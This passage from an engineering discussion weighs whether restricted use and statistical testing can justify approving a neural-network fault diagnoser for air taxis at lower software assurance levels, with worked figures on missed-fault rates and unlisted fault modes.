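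This objection is more serious when a misdiagnosis would have worse consequences. If motor faults occur once in 10,000 flight hours, a diagnoser could miss up to a tenth of them and keep the rate of missed faults within the level C limit of 1 in 100,000 hours. A test on 29 independent, representative faults without a miss would support a miss rate of at most a tenth at 95 per cent confidence. If a missed fault were catastrophic, the diagnoser could miss only 1 in 100,000 faults, and the same test would need about 300,000 faults. Statistical evidence can therefore support process evidence at level C but is infeasible to collect at level A. False alarms need a separate calculation.

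The restriction also limits the harm from unlisted faults. Suppose a fleet of 500 air taxis flies a total of 500,000 hours a year, and one unlisted fault mode occurs once in 10 million hours, or about once in 20 years for the fleet. If a missed fault had only a major effect, this mode would use up 1 per cent of the permitted rate. If the effect were catastrophic, it would occur at 100 times the permitted rate, and monitoring in service would probably not reveal it for years. An unlisted mode frequent enough to break the level C limit on its own would occur at least five times a year, so the operator would have a good chance of noticing it and retraining the network.

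Restricted use is therefore a reasonable basis for approving a diagnoser at level C or D, but a weak one for anything more critical. Even at the lower levels, the argument holds only if engineers have correctly judged the worst effect of a misdiagnosis. They judge this from the faults they know about, so an unlisted fault could make a missed diagnosis far more dangerous than the diagnoser's assigned level implies.
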